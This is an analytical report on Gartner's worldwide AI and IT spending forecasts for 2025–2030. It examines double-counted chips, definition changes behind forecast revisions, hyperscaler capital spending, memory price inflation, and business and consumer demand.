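Comparing a gross total with a country's gross domestic product (GDP) makes the total look too large, because GDP counts only value added. When Gartner raised its IT forecast to $6.37 trillion in July 2026, The Stack (2026) wrote that this was more than the combined GDP of Saudi Arabia, Switzerland and the UK. In the chip example, the same activity counts as $60,000 in GDP and $102,000 in sales.

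Gartner's January total of $2.5 trillion equals about 2% of world GDP, which is roughly $120 trillion a year, but that percentage is not AI's share of the world economy. Some chips appear twice in the total. Even without those duplicates, the total would still include the value of electricity, office space and other things that AI companies buy, which GDP counts as the output of other industries.

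Capital spending is easier to compare with GDP, because investment is a component of GDP and each new server is counted once, at the price its final buyer pays. Hong reports that Gartner expects AI capital spending to approach $2 trillion a year by 2030, well over 1% of world GDP.

The Next Platform calculated that AI would make up 41.5% of IT spending in 2026, up from 31.7% in 2025. This share has a different flaw, because the AI total includes chips and the IT forecast has no line for them. Gartner (2026) did not add one when it revised the forecast in July. In the example, IT spending would be $72,000 for the server, the rent and the assistant. AI spending would be $102,000, or 142% of IT spending, although the correct share is 100%.

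Subtracting the September 2025 figure for chips from the January AI total lowers AI's share of worldwide IT spending, as forecast in February 2026, from 41% to about 37%. That 37% still includes the full price of phones and probably of much software, so it does not measure how much IT spending goes to AI features.

The Next Platform also concluded that IT spending on everything except AI would shrink a little every year. Subtracting Gartner's AI total from its February IT total gives a 4.5% fall, from $3.80 trillion in 2025 to $3.63 trillion in 2026. However, the AI total includes chips, which the IT total leaves out. Excluding chips from the AI total reduces the fall to 2.8%. Much of the remaining fall could come from existing products gaining AI features.

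The data center figures have the same problem. In July Gartner forecast $822 billion of spending in 2026 on all data center systems, whether for AI or not. The November figures imply about $983 billion for AI servers, chips and network equipment alone. Gartner raised its AI total by less than $80 billion between those two dates, so revisions do not explain the difference. The AI figure can exceed the figure for all systems because it includes a separate count of chips.

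### Why Gartner adds up gross sales

Gartner says its IT forecasts help clients understand "market opportunities", and gross figures suit that purpose. A chip company planning a factory needs to know how much customers will spend on chips, and a server maker needs the same figure for servers. If Gartner subtracted chip spending from the server market, the server maker would see a figure far below its customers' budgets.

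Gross sales are also easier to estimate, because Gartner can start from companies' published revenue. To calculate value added, it would need to know what each company paid for the inputs to its AI products, which few disclose.

These arguments support the figures for separate markets better than they support the total. No company sells chips, servers, phones, software and consulting to everyone, so $2.5 trillion is not the size of any seller's market. It gives a rough idea of how much business AI brings to all the sellers together, provided that readers know some of them sell to one another. According to Columbus, Gartner's clients have had a note saying so since at least July 2026, but Gartner's public announcements of September 2025, May 2026 and November 2026 contain no such warning. The tables since January also have no separate line for chips that readers could subtract.

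## Why has the forecast for 2026 kept rising?

Gartner has raised its forecast for 2026 AI spending four times in 14 months, from $2.02 trillion to about $2.75 trillion. The first increase, between September 2025 and January 2026, accounts for about 70% of the total rise, probably mostly because Gartner counted more things as AI. The three increases since then are much smaller, and nearly all of the extra spending is on infrastructure.

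| Edition | Announced | AI spending in 2026 | Change | Growth over 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2Q25 | September 2025 | $2.023 trillion | | 37% |
| 4Q25 | January 2026 | $2.528 trillion | +$505 billion | 44% |
| 1Q26 | May 2026 | $2.596 trillion | +$68 billion | 47% |
| 2Q26 | September 2026 | $2.670 trillion | +$75 billion | 49.5% |
| 3Q26 | November 2026 | about $2.75 trillion | about +$75 billion | about 53% |

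The first three rows come from Gartner's public tables. The last two rely partly on Software Strategies Blog's *Posts tagged ‘AI market forecast’* (2026), which summarizes the editions that Gartner's clients received in July and October.

### The $505 billion step

The forecast has risen because Gartner raised both its estimate of spending in 2025 and the growth it expected in 2026. In September 2025, Gartner estimated that year's spending at $1.479 trillion and expected it to grow by 36.8% in 2026. In January 2026, it raised those figures to $1.757 trillion and 43.9%.

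Three-quarters of the increase in Gartner's forecast for 2026 came from a higher estimate for 2025, a year that was almost over. At the old growth rate, that change alone would have raised the 2026 forecast by $381 billion, to $2.404 trillion. Faster forecast growth added the other $124 billion.

The same calculation for each market shows how the spending is distributed. The two tables divide software differently, so the third row combines all markets except services and infrastructure.

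| Market | September forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | January forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | Change | Due to new 2025 figure | Due to new growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 324.7 | 588.6 | +264.0 | +180.3 | +83.7 |
| Infrastructure | 1,172.7 | 1,366.4 | +193.7 | +107.9 | +85.8 |
| Software and related lines | 525.3 | 572.8 | +47.5 | +67.8 | −20.3 |
| Total | 2,022.6 | 2,527.8 | +505.2 | +356.0 | +149.2 |

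By this calculation, the new figures for 2025 account for $356 billion of the increase in the 2026 forecast, instead of $381 billion. The amount is smaller because Gartner raised its 2025 estimate most for services, the market it had expected to grow slowest. Applying the average growth rate to the whole 2025 revision therefore overstates its effect on the 2026 forecast.

Services account for more than half of this increase, which is surprising because so much of the public discussion was about data centers. Gartner raised its estimate of 2025 spending on AI services by 56% and its forecast of their growth in 2026 from 15% to 34%. It slightly lowered its growth forecast for software, so its forecast of 2026 software spending rose only because its 2025 figure did.

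### How much of the increase was a wider definition?

Gartner raised its estimate for 2025 by $279 billion. Some of the increase could come from four more months of company results. The rest would come from a wider scope, with Gartner counting spending it had previously left out or treating more of an existing market as AI. Gartner has not published a reconciliation of the two tables, so nobody outside the firm can know the exact split, but two comparisons help to estimate it.

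Gartner raised its figure for 2024 by 15.8% in its December client edition, although the year was long over. Most of that increase presumably reflects a change in what Gartner counts. If the wider scope also raised the 2025 figure by 15.8%, it added $233 billion, and new data would account for the remaining $46 billion or so of the 2025 increase.

This method assumes that the newly counted spending grew as fast as everything else. But AI cybersecurity, which had no line of its own in September, grew much faster, more than doubling in 2025, so the share due to wider scope could be larger. The share could also be smaller if Gartner obtained better figures for 2024 late in 2025, for example from private companies that do not publish accounts.

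The 2024 revision was also uneven. Software Strategies Blog's *Posts tagged ‘AI Spending’* (2026) lists 2024 infrastructure spending as $624.8 billion in the December edition, 7% more than the sum of the corresponding lines in September. Services and software together rose 28%. If Gartner widened its definition, it did so mainly outside hardware.

The other comparison is with Gartner's forecast of all IT spending. In July 2025 Gartner (2025) estimated that the world would spend $1.686 trillion on IT services that year. By February 2026 it had raised this estimate to $1.718 trillion, an increase of $31 billion. In its AI forecasts from the same two quarterly rounds, it raised its estimate of spending on AI services by $157 billion. Even if all of the additional $31 billion was for AI, at least $125 billion of the increase in AI services must be work that Gartner had already included in its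 figures for IT services or doesn't count as IT services at all.

The forecasts of growth show a similar pattern. In October 2025 Gartner expected spending on IT services to rise by $150 billion in 2026, and in February it expected a rise of $149 billion. Over roughly the same period, its forecast of the increase in spending on AI services went from $42 billion to $149 billion. The January figures therefore imply that AI accounts for practically all the growth in IT services, up from less than a third a few months earlier. Perhaps Gartner learned that customers were replacing ordinary projects with AI projects faster than it had thought, but it did not expect their total spending on services to grow by more than it had forecast in October.

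New data may explain more of the increase for infrastructure. Between July and February, Gartner raised its 2025 estimates in the IT forecast by $21 billion for data center systems (servers and other data center equipment) and by $29 billion for devices. These increases total $50 billion, compared with an $81 billion increase for AI infrastructure. Not all of the $50 billion was for AI, but the AI forecast also counts chips separately.

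Most of the $279 billion increase in Gartner's 2025 figure since September, probably about four-fifths, therefore comes from counting more kinds of spending rather than from higher spending than Gartner had expected.

The Next Platform sees this as a normal stage in the life of a technology. It points out that the markets for cloud computing and server virtualization (software that lets one server do the work of several) also "grew" as analysts reclassified existing products. Gartner had already widened its definition once. Its March 2025 forecast covered only generative AI and included $28 billion for services, while its forecast six months later covered all AI and included $283 billion for services. Gartner's headline figure for 2025 rose from $644 billion to $1.757 trillion in less than ten months.

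### What has changed since January

The main categories are stable enough from January onward to compare directly. The November column below uses figures that EconoTimes reported, and "other markets" is the rest of the total.

| Market | January forecast for 2026 ($ billion) | May | November | Change since January |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI infrastructure | 1,366 | 1,432 | 1,563 | +197 |
| AI services | 589 | 586 | 576 | −13 |
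| AI software | 452 | 453 | 458 | +6 |
| AI agents and assistants | | | 30 | +30 |
| Other markets | 120 | 125 | 119 | −1 |
| Total | 2,528 | 2,596 | 2,746 | +218 |

Infrastructure accounts for 90% of the increase. The forecast for server spending alone rose by $106 billion, from $422 billion in the December client edition to $528 billion in November. Gartner attributes the growth in server spending to construction by hyperscalers and neoclouds and to higher server prices, which follow the price of memory chips.

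The remaining $91 billion of the infrastructure increase is harder to interpret because Gartner appears to count chips twice. If chips make up two-thirds of a server's price, an additional $106 billion of servers contains about $70 billion of chips, which Gartner would count twice. The overlap is smaller if customers are paying more mainly for memory, which Gartner apparently doesn't count separately. Still, a burst of orders from data center builders can raise the forecast by considerably more than the builders spend.

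By contrast, Gartner has lowered its 2026 forecast for services by about 2% since January, and in July it cut its services forecast for every year through 2030. Gibson quotes Lovelock as explaining that companies were using service providers less often for large transformations and more often for small indirect projects. The cut is small compared with the $264 billion that Gartner had added to its services forecast a few months earlier.

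The only clear change of definition since January came in the July edition, which added consumer agents and assistants. Gartner put them in a new market with the cross-vendor agents and assistants it had previously counted under AI software. By November it forecast $30 billion for this market in 2026. Nearly all of that must be for assistants, presumably including chatbot subscriptions, because in July Software Strategies Blog found just $27 million for consumer agents and $347 million for cross-vendor ones.

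Gartner had previously counted part of the new market as AI software, so less than $30 billion of it was new to the total. Had the definition not changed, the 2026 forecast would have risen by $188 billion to $218 billion since January, or 7% to 9%. That is a substantial revision for a year already under way, but much less than the 36% increase since September 2025.

Percentage growth can mislead here too. In July Gartner cut its forecast for 2026 spending on AI models to about $28.3 billion, from $32.6 billion in May, yet raised the growth it expected from 110% to 117%. The growth rate went up because Gartner had also lowered its estimate for 2025, from $15.5 billion to about $13 billion. Software Strategies Blog interprets the two changes as a forecast that companies will use AI more but choose cheaper models. That may be right, but the lower 2025 estimate is enough to explain the higher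 growth rate.

Gartner's figures for securing AI systems are the same in the July, October and December editions for every year that all three cover, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026). The blog notes that either Gartner's view is settled or its analysts did not revisit the segment, and that the workbooks do not show which. The total in each edition may therefore combine new estimates for servers with much older ones for smaller markets.

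Gartner also has not raised its forecast for every kind of AI spending. The same blog compared the December and October forecasts for 2027. Gartner raised its forecast for AI-optimized servers by 80% and for agents built into software by only 2.5%, but cut its forecast for tools to build agents by 21.5% and for tools to monitor and govern them by 19%. A firm that simply wanted a bigger number would have had little reason to make those cuts, so the revisions look more like a response to one very strong market.

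### Has Gartner been consistently too low?

The AI forecast is too new to have much of a record. Gartner has published only five figures for 2026, and the largest change between them came mainly from a new definition. The older IT forecast is a better test. Gartner made its largest upward revision to the 2026 IT figure in April 2026 (Gartner, 2026). *IT spend will breach $7trn for the first time in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) gives the most recent figures, published in October.

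| Forecast made | IT spending in 2026 ($ billion) | Growth | Data center systems ($ billion) | Growth | Everything else ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 6,084 | 9.8% | 582 | 19.0% | 5,502 |
| February 2026 | 6,155 | 10.8% | 653 | 31.7% | 5,502 |
| April 2026 | 6,317 | 13.5% | 788 | 55.8% | 5,529 |
| July 2026 | 6,369 | 14.2% | 822 | 62.5% | 5,547 |
| October 2026 | 6,391 | 14.5% | 879 | 73.8% | 5,512 |

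Over the year Gartner raised its forecast of IT spending by $307 billion, and $297 billion of that was for data center systems. The rest of the forecast, which covers phones, software, services and telecommunications, is still 86% of the total, and it changed by only 0.2% overall.

The table includes earlier years to show whether the rise in the 2026 forecast was a one-off. It compares Gartner's first forecast for each year, made the previous October, with the latest available estimate, which for 2026 is still a forecast.

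| Year | IT spending growth, first forecast | Latest estimate | Data center systems growth, first forecast | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.1% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| 2024 | 8.0% | 7.4% | 9.5% | 40.3% |
| 2025 | 9.3% | 10.7% | 15.5% | 51.6% |
| 2026 | 9.8% | 14.5% | 19.0% | 73.8% |

Gartner's first forecast of total IT spending was too high in two years and too low in the other two. Gartner also revised its forecasts both up and down. Gartner (2024) cut its forecast for 2024 growth from 8% to 6.8% in January 2024, later raised it back to 8%, and then settled on a slightly lower figure. For 2025, Gartner started the year expecting 9.8% growth, cut that to 7.9% by July because companies were postponing new spending, and then found that growth had exceeded 10%.

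Gartner's first forecast for data center systems was too low every time, and the error grew each year. In October 2023, Gartner (2023) said that generative AI had not yet materially affected IT spending and expected spending on data center systems to grow by less than 10% in 2024, but it grew by 40%. A year later, Gartner (2024) expected the market to grow by almost $50 billion in 2025, but it grew by about $172 billion. In the same announcement, Gartner forecast that sales of all types of servers would reach $332 billion in 2028. It now expects buyers to spend $528 billion on AI-optimized servers alone in 2026.

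In both 2024 and 2025, Gartner estimated very fast growth for the current year and wrongly assumed that growth would fall by more than half the next year. In October 2024 it estimated 35% growth for that year and forecast 15.5% for 2025. In October 2025 it estimated 47% and forecast 19% for 2026. Both times growth sped up. The assumption was defensible, since few markets of that size grow by 40% a year for long, and in October 2025 Lovelock pointed out that limited supply was holding back server sales. But hyperscalers kept raising their budgets, so Gartner raised its forecast.

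The AI forecast contains at least one clear example of the same error. In March 2025, Gartner put spending on servers for generative AI at $136 billion in 2024 and $181 billion in 2025. In September, it put spending on AI-optimized servers at $140 billion in 2024 and $268 billion in 2025. The 2024 figures nearly match, so the two categories probably cover mostly the same machines. The 48% increase in the 2025 figure is therefore mostly due to Gartner raising its forecast within six months, rather than counting different machines.

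In March 2024 Gartner forecast that spending on AI software would reach $297.9 billion in 2027. By November 2026 its forecast for 2027 was $649 billion. Gartner may have started to count more software as AI between the two forecasts, so the increase is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

A forecaster that uses all its information should be about as likely to lower its next forecast as to raise it. Gartner raised its 2026 figure for data center systems at all four updates. A reader who knew the record in January 2026 could reasonably have guessed that the infrastructure part of the AI forecast would rise during the year, though not by how much. There was no similar reason to expect the services or software figures to rise.

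This evidence covers only four years. Three of them fall in the same boom, and Gartner's errors in those three years share a cause, so counting them as three independent failures would overstate the case for a permanent bias.

Gartner also changes the starting figures in its IT forecast, which makes it risky to compare dollar totals across years. In July 2024, Gartner (2024) lowered its growth forecast for that year from 8% to 7.5% but raised the dollar total from $5.06 trillion to $5.26 trillion. Some changes make the market look smaller. Between October 2024 and July 2025, Gartner reduced its figure for communications services in 2024 by $274 billion, or 18%, again without explaining why in its announcement. Gartner often changes figures for past years, but the redefinition of AI spending was unusually large.

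### The outlook to 2030

The October 2026 edition extends to 2030, when Gartner expects AI spending to reach $7.01 trillion. The totals for 2028 and 2029 in this table are calculated from the yearly increases that Software Strategies Blog reports.

| Year | AI spending ($ trillion) | Added during the year ($ trillion) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 2.75 | 0.95 | 53% |
| 2027 | 4.05 | 1.30 | 47.5% |
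| 2028 | 5.19 | 1.14 | 28% |
| 2029 | 6.11 | 0.92 | 18% |
| 2030 | 7.01 | 0.90 | 15% |

Gartner expects growth in worldwide AI spending to slow sharply in 2028. Spending would still rise by $1.14 trillion that year, about as much as Gartner now estimates the world spent on AI in all of 2024.

Gartner has raised its forecasts for these later years far more than its forecast for 2026. In less than three months, between July and October, it raised the forecast for 2026 by 3%, for 2027 by 11% and for 2030 by 18%, or more than $1 trillion. The forecast for 2029 was $4.71 trillion in the December 2025 edition, which ended in that year, and is about 30% higher in the October edition. Because the revisions are so large, the 2030 figure is better read as a result of Gartner's current assumptions about data center construction than as an estimate with a known margin of error.

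Almost all of the recent change is again in infrastructure. In October Gartner raised its 2027 forecast for infrastructure by $420 billion, but the total rose by only $413 billion because it cut its software forecast slightly. It now expects infrastructure to make up 59% of AI spending in 2027, up from 57% in 2026.

Gartner has also pushed back the slowdown it expects. In July it expected growth to drop to 36% in 2027 and 21% in 2028. Now it expects growth of 47.5% in 2027, followed by a steeper drop, to 28%, in 2028. Its IT forecast has changed in a similar way. It now expects spending on data center systems to grow by 55.5% in 2027, whereas a year earlier it had expected growth to fall to 19% in 2026. In October 2024, Lovelock thought total IT spending would pass $7 trillion in 2028. Gartner now expects it to reach $7.35 trillion in 2027.

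Gartner may keep pushing back the slowdown it forecasts, and $7.01 trillion may prove too low, but Gartner has also forecast too high when a market turned. In October 2022 Gartner (2022) forecast that IT spending would grow 5.1% in 2023, and Lovelock called companies' IT spending "recession-proof". Within three months Gartner (2023) had cut the forecast to 2.4%, mainly because inflation had left consumers with less to spend on devices. The table in Semiconductor Digest's *Gartner Forecasts Worldwide IT Spending to Grow 5.1% in 2023* showed spending on devices falling by 0.6% in 2023, and a year later Gartner estimated the fall at 10%.

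Lovelock was broadly right that companies would keep spending, and the error came from buyers who could easily postpone a purchase. In the AI forecast, the most important buyers are the few companies that build data centers. Gartner underestimated their spending while they were raising their budgets, and it has since raised its forecast for 2027 to match. If they cut their budgets, the latest forecast will be too high by much more than the one from January.

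## Who spends the money, and why?

Technology companies that build data centers account for a little over a third of the AI spending that Gartner expects in 2026. Businesses buying software and services account for more than two-fifths, and consumers buying phones and PCs for about a fifth. Gartner's public tables do not divide the total by type of buyer, so these shares are estimates that assign each market to the group that probably buys most of it.

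| Main buyers | Markets | 2026 ($ billion) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology companies | Servers, chips and network equipment | 983 | 36% |
| Businesses | Services, software, cybersecurity, models, platforms, data and rented computing | 1,194 | 43% |
| Consumers | Phones, PCs, and agents and assistants | 568 | 21% |

Most of these amounts come from Gartner's November forecast, as listed by market in the Chinese news report *Gartner预测：2027年全球人工智能支出将突破4万亿美元* (IT之家, 2026). Gartner published the phone and PC figures in September 2025, and the $42 billion figure for rented computing is from August 2026.

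The boundaries between these groups are rough. Banks and governments buy some AI-optimized servers, companies buy many of the AI PCs, and AI developers rent computing too. The amount for technology companies is also too high, because most of the chips in it are probably counted again as part of the servers. Without that double counting, businesses would have an even larger share.

In Gartner's May table, the markets outside infrastructure grow by $375 billion in 2026, 45% of the total increase. That does not seem to fit the way Gartner presents the forecast. In the headline of its May announcement, Gartner described AI spending as "dominated by vendors and hyperscalers", and Lovelock said that enterprises had "yet to really flex their spending potential".

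Much of the difference comes from embedded AI, which vendors decide to add to their products and customers then pay for. Technology companies can therefore decide how fast Gartner's total grows even though businesses and consumers pay for a large part of it.

### The companies building data centers

Four American companies, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, do most of the building. In October, Fortune reported their plans for 2026 in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree*. Tom's Hardware put their 2025 capital spending at about $410 billion in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*. At the top of the planned range, that total would rise by 80% in 2026.

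| Company | 2025 ($ billion) | Plan for 2026 ($ billion) | July to September 2026 ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 128 | about 220 | 75.9 |
| Alphabet (Google) | about 91 | 195 to 205 | 51.4 |
| Microsoft | | about 170 | 45.2 |
| Meta | | up to 145 | |
| Total | about 410 | up to 740 | |

Amazon's 2025 figure comes from *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (D'Innocenzio, 2026). Alphabet's is calculated from the quarterly spending and growth rates in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). Subtracting both from $410 billion leaves about $190 billion for Microsoft and Meta together in 2025.

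The companies may spend slightly less than planned. Alphabet has increased its spending in each of the past four quarters, but Rijo calculates that it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the last three months of 2026 to meet its plan, at least 23% more than in its record third quarter. If it only matched the third quarter, it would finish the year at about $183 billion. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the September quarter after forecasting more than $50 billion, according to *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon looks closer to its target, since it spent about $211 billion in the 12 months to September.

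The share of this money that goes to AI can only be estimated, partly because the same data center can serve both AI and ordinary cloud customers. Amazon's $220 billion also includes spending on robots and satellites, D'Innocenzio notes. Most of the total is for Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, according to 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of Amazon's October call with investors.

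Amazon (2026) reported that its purchases of property and equipment had risen by $94.8 billion in a year, primarily because of AI. That increase equals 45% of its purchases over the 12 months. AI's full share must be higher, because Amazon was already building AI data centers a year earlier.

Alphabet's figures allow a better estimate, because its growth rates imply that it was spending about $55 billion a year in the second half of 2024. Even if none of that was for AI, and its non-AI spending has stayed at that level since, AI accounts for more than 70% of its 2026 plan. Some of the 2024 spending was certainly for AI, so the true share is probably higher. For the four companies together, a reasonable guess is three-quarters, or about $550 billion.

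Capital spending figures also leave out some of the AI hardware that Alphabet pays for. Google now sells complete systems built around its own AI chips, and companies normally record goods held for sale as inventory. Rijo reports that Alphabet's inventory rose from $2.4 billion to $13.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Alphabet did not explain the increase, but unsold AI systems are the likely cause.

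In September 2025 Lovelock said that AI investment was expanding beyond the American giants to Chinese companies and new AI cloud providers. Spending by these other builders is harder to add up.

If all of the four companies' capital spending is for AI, subtracting it from Will Sommer's estimate of nearly $1 trillion for all AI providers leaves roughly $250 billion for the others. If three-quarters of it is for AI, the others account for roughly $450 billion. They would include Oracle, neoclouds such as CoreWeave, and Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

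Dollar figures probably understate how much equipment the Chinese companies buy, because Gartner assumes much lower prices in China. That equipment may be less powerful, though, because US export restrictions keep the best chips out of the country.

### Why they are building

The companies say they can't supply as much computing as customers want. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon earnings preview* that Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy said customers had booked AWS's capacity for the rest of 2026 and most of 2027. Jassy told investors in October that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were "gobbling it up" almost as fast.

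Signed contracts support the claim. As of October, AWS customers had committed to $578 billion in future purchases, according to 鲍. This backlog had more than doubled in a year and equals about three years of AWS's current sales. Google Cloud's backlog passed $500 billion in July, when Alphabet also raised its capital spending plan (财联社, *云积压订单超5000亿美元也难救股价*, 2026). Google Cloud's revenue then doubled to $31 billion in the third quarter (Gerut, *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*, 2026).

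A backlog is stronger evidence of demand than a chief executive's description, but it does not show who will eventually use the computing. Amazon says Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Oracle were among the customers that signed new agreements with AWS in the third quarter. Some of these agreements may have little to do with AI. But when an AI developer rents servers to train its next model, its demand depends on investors' money or on what it hopes to sell later. Computing can therefore be scarce now even if there turn out to be too few paying users.

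In May, Gartner's Lovelock said that cloud providers were expanding capacity "in anticipation of" the work that AI models and agents would create. This suggests they were building ahead of demand, whereas Amazon says it is behind demand. Both can be true because a data center takes years to plan and build. Customers may fill every server that Amazon installs in 2026 while Amazon starts on buildings for customers it expects in 2028.

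By November, Lovelock thought demand had grown faster than expected. He cited inference, which means running a trained model to answer requests, and said that training new models was also taking more and more computing. Demand for inference grows as people use AI more, but a developer can decide to train a larger model before anyone has paid for it.

Jassy also gave reasons that do not depend on current orders. According to 鲍, Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity and said that Amazon had to invest to keep its lead. He also expects AI to bring in other business. He argued that companies that keep their data and applications on AWS will want to run AI there, and that their AI will use more of Amazon's ordinary computing, storage and networking.

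Each company may reasonably fear losing customers to the others if it builds too little capacity. But if all of them build enough to lead the market, they could end up with more than the market needs.

### How much of the growth is higher prices?

Part of the extra money covers higher prices for memory chips and buys no extra computing. According to Gibson, Gartner found in October that demand from data centers had more than doubled memory prices in 12 months. Lovelock calls the effect "memflation" and expects it to last through 2027.

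In April Gartner had already noted record price increases for high-bandwidth memory, the fast kind that sits next to an AI processor and feeds it data. *AI infrastructure spending to top $2 trillion next year*, by Shepherd (2026), cites memory prices and demand for inference as reasons for the rising cost of AI servers.

Gartner has not published a matching price index for servers, so estimating the effect requires assuming how much of a server's price is memory. Suppose it is a fifth, and a cloud company buys 1,000 servers in 2025 at $100,000 each, including $20,000 of memory, for a total of $100 million. Memory prices then double while the rest of the server's price stays the same, so a server costs $120,000 in 2026. The company buys 1,550 servers that year and spends $186 million.

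Its spending has risen by 86%, but it has only 55% more servers. At the old price, the 550 additional servers would have cost $55 million. The other $31 million of the increase comes from the higher price of memory in all 1,550 machines.

Gartner's figure for AI-optimized servers is also growing by roughly 86%, the same rate as in the example. The January forecast implied about $283 billion of server spending in 2025, and the November forecast for 2026 is $528 billion. The table applies the same calculation to those totals, using three assumed values for memory's share of the 2025 price.

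| Memory's share of the 2025 price | Rise in server price | Growth in servers bought | Extra spending due to quantity ($ billion) | Extra spending due to price ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 69% | 196 | 48 |
| 20% | 20% | 55% | 157 | 88 |
| 30% | 30% | 43% | 123 | 122 |

So higher prices might explain a fifth to half of the growth in server spending. The estimate is rough, partly because memory prices rose gradually. The average for 2026 may be less than double the 2025 average, which would make the price effect smaller. High-bandwidth memory prices may also have moved differently from other memory prices. But even if higher prices explain half the growth, buyers would get over 40% more servers than in 2025.

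Computing capacity has probably grown faster than the number of servers, because newer processors do more calculations. The price effect in the table still matters, because that money would have bought more servers if memory had stayed cheap.

Higher prices may explain an even larger share of the revision to Gartner's forecast than of the growth in spending. Gartner has raised its forecast for 2026 server spending by $106 billion since December 2025. If memory made up a fifth of the price of a server, an unexpected doubling of memory prices would have added $84 billion without any increase in the number of servers sold. Gartner had probably allowed for some increase in December, so the actual contribution is likely to be smaller. Still, not all of the revision is evidence that companies want more computing than Gartner expected.

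Capital spending plans can also grow because prices rise. In July Amazon raised its plan for the year by 10%, from $200 billion to $220 billion. If equipment prices had risen by 10% since February, the larger budget would buy only as much equipment as the old one would have bought in February.

### Businesses and the Trough of Disillusionment

Gartner's forecast for business spending relies on its "hype cycle", a chart of how expectations of a new technology change over time. Expectations climb after a breakthrough to a "Peak of Inflated Expectations". They drop into the "Trough of Disillusionment" when early projects disappoint, then recover as companies learn what the technology is good for. In the final stage, the "Plateau of Productivity", ordinary companies use the technology routinely.

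The chart tracks expectations rather than sales, so Gartner can place AI in the trough throughout 2026 and still forecast 44% growth in spending. Outsiders cannot easily test the placement because Gartner's analysts position technologies on the curve largely by judgment.

In March 2025, Gartner had already reported that many early trials of generative AI had failed and that companies were dissatisfied with the results. Lovelock expected chief information officers to cut back on trials and building their own systems, and to rely instead on AI features from their existing software providers.

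Lovelock repeated the argument in January 2026, when Gartner quoted him as saying that, because of the trough, companies would turn to existing suppliers rather than a "new moonshot project". A new feature in familiar software is less risky than a new system because the vendor has paid to develop it, the buyer already has a contract, and the cost is usually known in advance. He added that returns would have to become more predictable before companies could use AI on a large scale.

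The prediction is plausible, but it would probably have come true without any disillusionment. Vendors are adding the new features anyway, so enthusiastic customers would receive them just as skeptical ones do. Companies' reliance on existing suppliers for most of their AI is therefore weak evidence that they are disappointed with it.

Gartner's later announcements mostly describe cautious buyers. In May Lovelock said that companies had little interest in using AI to make disruptive changes and preferred small projects that improved efficiency. Chief information officers were struggling to prove that AI was worth the money. In July Gartner added that inflation, shortages, memory costs and the funding of AI projects were straining technology budgets. At its November conference in Barcelona, its analysts warned that organizations could lose momentum through unrestrained use of AI if they had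 no strategy for it, according to Shepherd.

But Lovelock also predicted in May that 2026 would be the "inflection year" in which companies began to spend much more. Gartner's forecasts show little sign of this so far. Since January, Gartner has slightly lowered its combined 2026 forecast for AI services and AI software, to $1.034 trillion, while raising its infrastructure forecast by 14%. If companies had suddenly become keener to buy, the forecasts for services and software should have risen too.

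Gartner doesn't expect a surge in 2027 either. It forecasts that AI software spending will grow 42% that year, compared with the 60% it forecast in January for 2026. Spending on software and services is growing fast, but about as fast as Gartner expected before the supposed turning point.

Companies seem to be paying for much of their AI by spending less on other things. In October, Gartner expected spending on IT services, excluding rented infrastructure, to rise by 4.4% in 2026, or about $66 billion. Its May estimate for 2025 and its November forecast for 2026 imply that spending on AI services will grow by about $140 billion. If all AI services are part of IT services, spending on other IT services will fall by about $74 billion, or 7%.

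Some of that fall could come from companies buying AI services instead of other services, and some could come from consulting firms relabeling the same work as AI projects. Either way, companies' total spending on services is rising by much less than their spending on AI services.

The best evidence of stronger demand comes from Amazon, one of the sellers. Its Bedrock service lets businesses use AI models from several developers. In October, Amazon reported that Fortune 500 companies, the 500 largest in the US by revenue, were spending nearly seven times as much on Bedrock as a year earlier. The number of tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write) processed by Bedrock had grown almost seventeenfold.

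Large companies are clearly using AI models far more than they did in 2025. But Gartner expects businesses to spend only $28 billion on generative AI models in 2026, so even very fast growth in that market adds little to a total that includes $1.034 trillion of services and software. Bedrock's growth may also include customers who moved from another supplier, so it does not measure how fast the whole market is growing.

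Business spending on AI is a better measure of demand when the price depends on use. A company that uses a model through Bedrock pays for what it uses, so its bill falls if its employees use it less, while a company that renews office software with an assistant included may pay the same whether or not anyone uses the assistant. Most of the business spending that Gartner counts as software appears to be of the second kind.

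### Consumers

Consumers spend a lot on devices that Gartner classes as AI, but there is little evidence that they buy them for the AI. In March 2025 Lovelock said consumers "are not chasing these features", yet Gartner expected devices with AI features to make up almost the entire consumer market by 2028.

Gartner's Ranjit Atwal saw more reason to upgrade. He said in September 2025 that NPUs would run AI models faster and more efficiently, so people would need the latest phones to get the best results. If many people were upgrading for that reason, total spending on devices should have grown unusually fast.

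Gartner's forecast for growth in device spending has barely changed, even though memory has made each device more expensive. In October 2025 Gartner expected spending on devices of all kinds to grow by about 7% in 2026, and it now expects growth of 7.2%, to $847 billion. Gibson quotes Lovelock as saying that higher prices support growth in spending but are likely to reduce demand. If spending grows as forecast and the average price of a device rises by more than 7.2%, people will buy fewer devices than in 2025.

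Gartner also became less optimistic about devices. Its forecast for 2026 rose from $856 billion in April to $868 billion in July, then fell by $21 billion in October. It had already warned in April that memory costs were leading people to keep cheaper devices for longer.

Gartner had expected growth in AI phones to come from cheaper models. If memory prices instead keep the average price at its 2025 level, spending could still reach the September 2025 forecast with sales of 487 million phones, rather than the 559 million Gartner expected.

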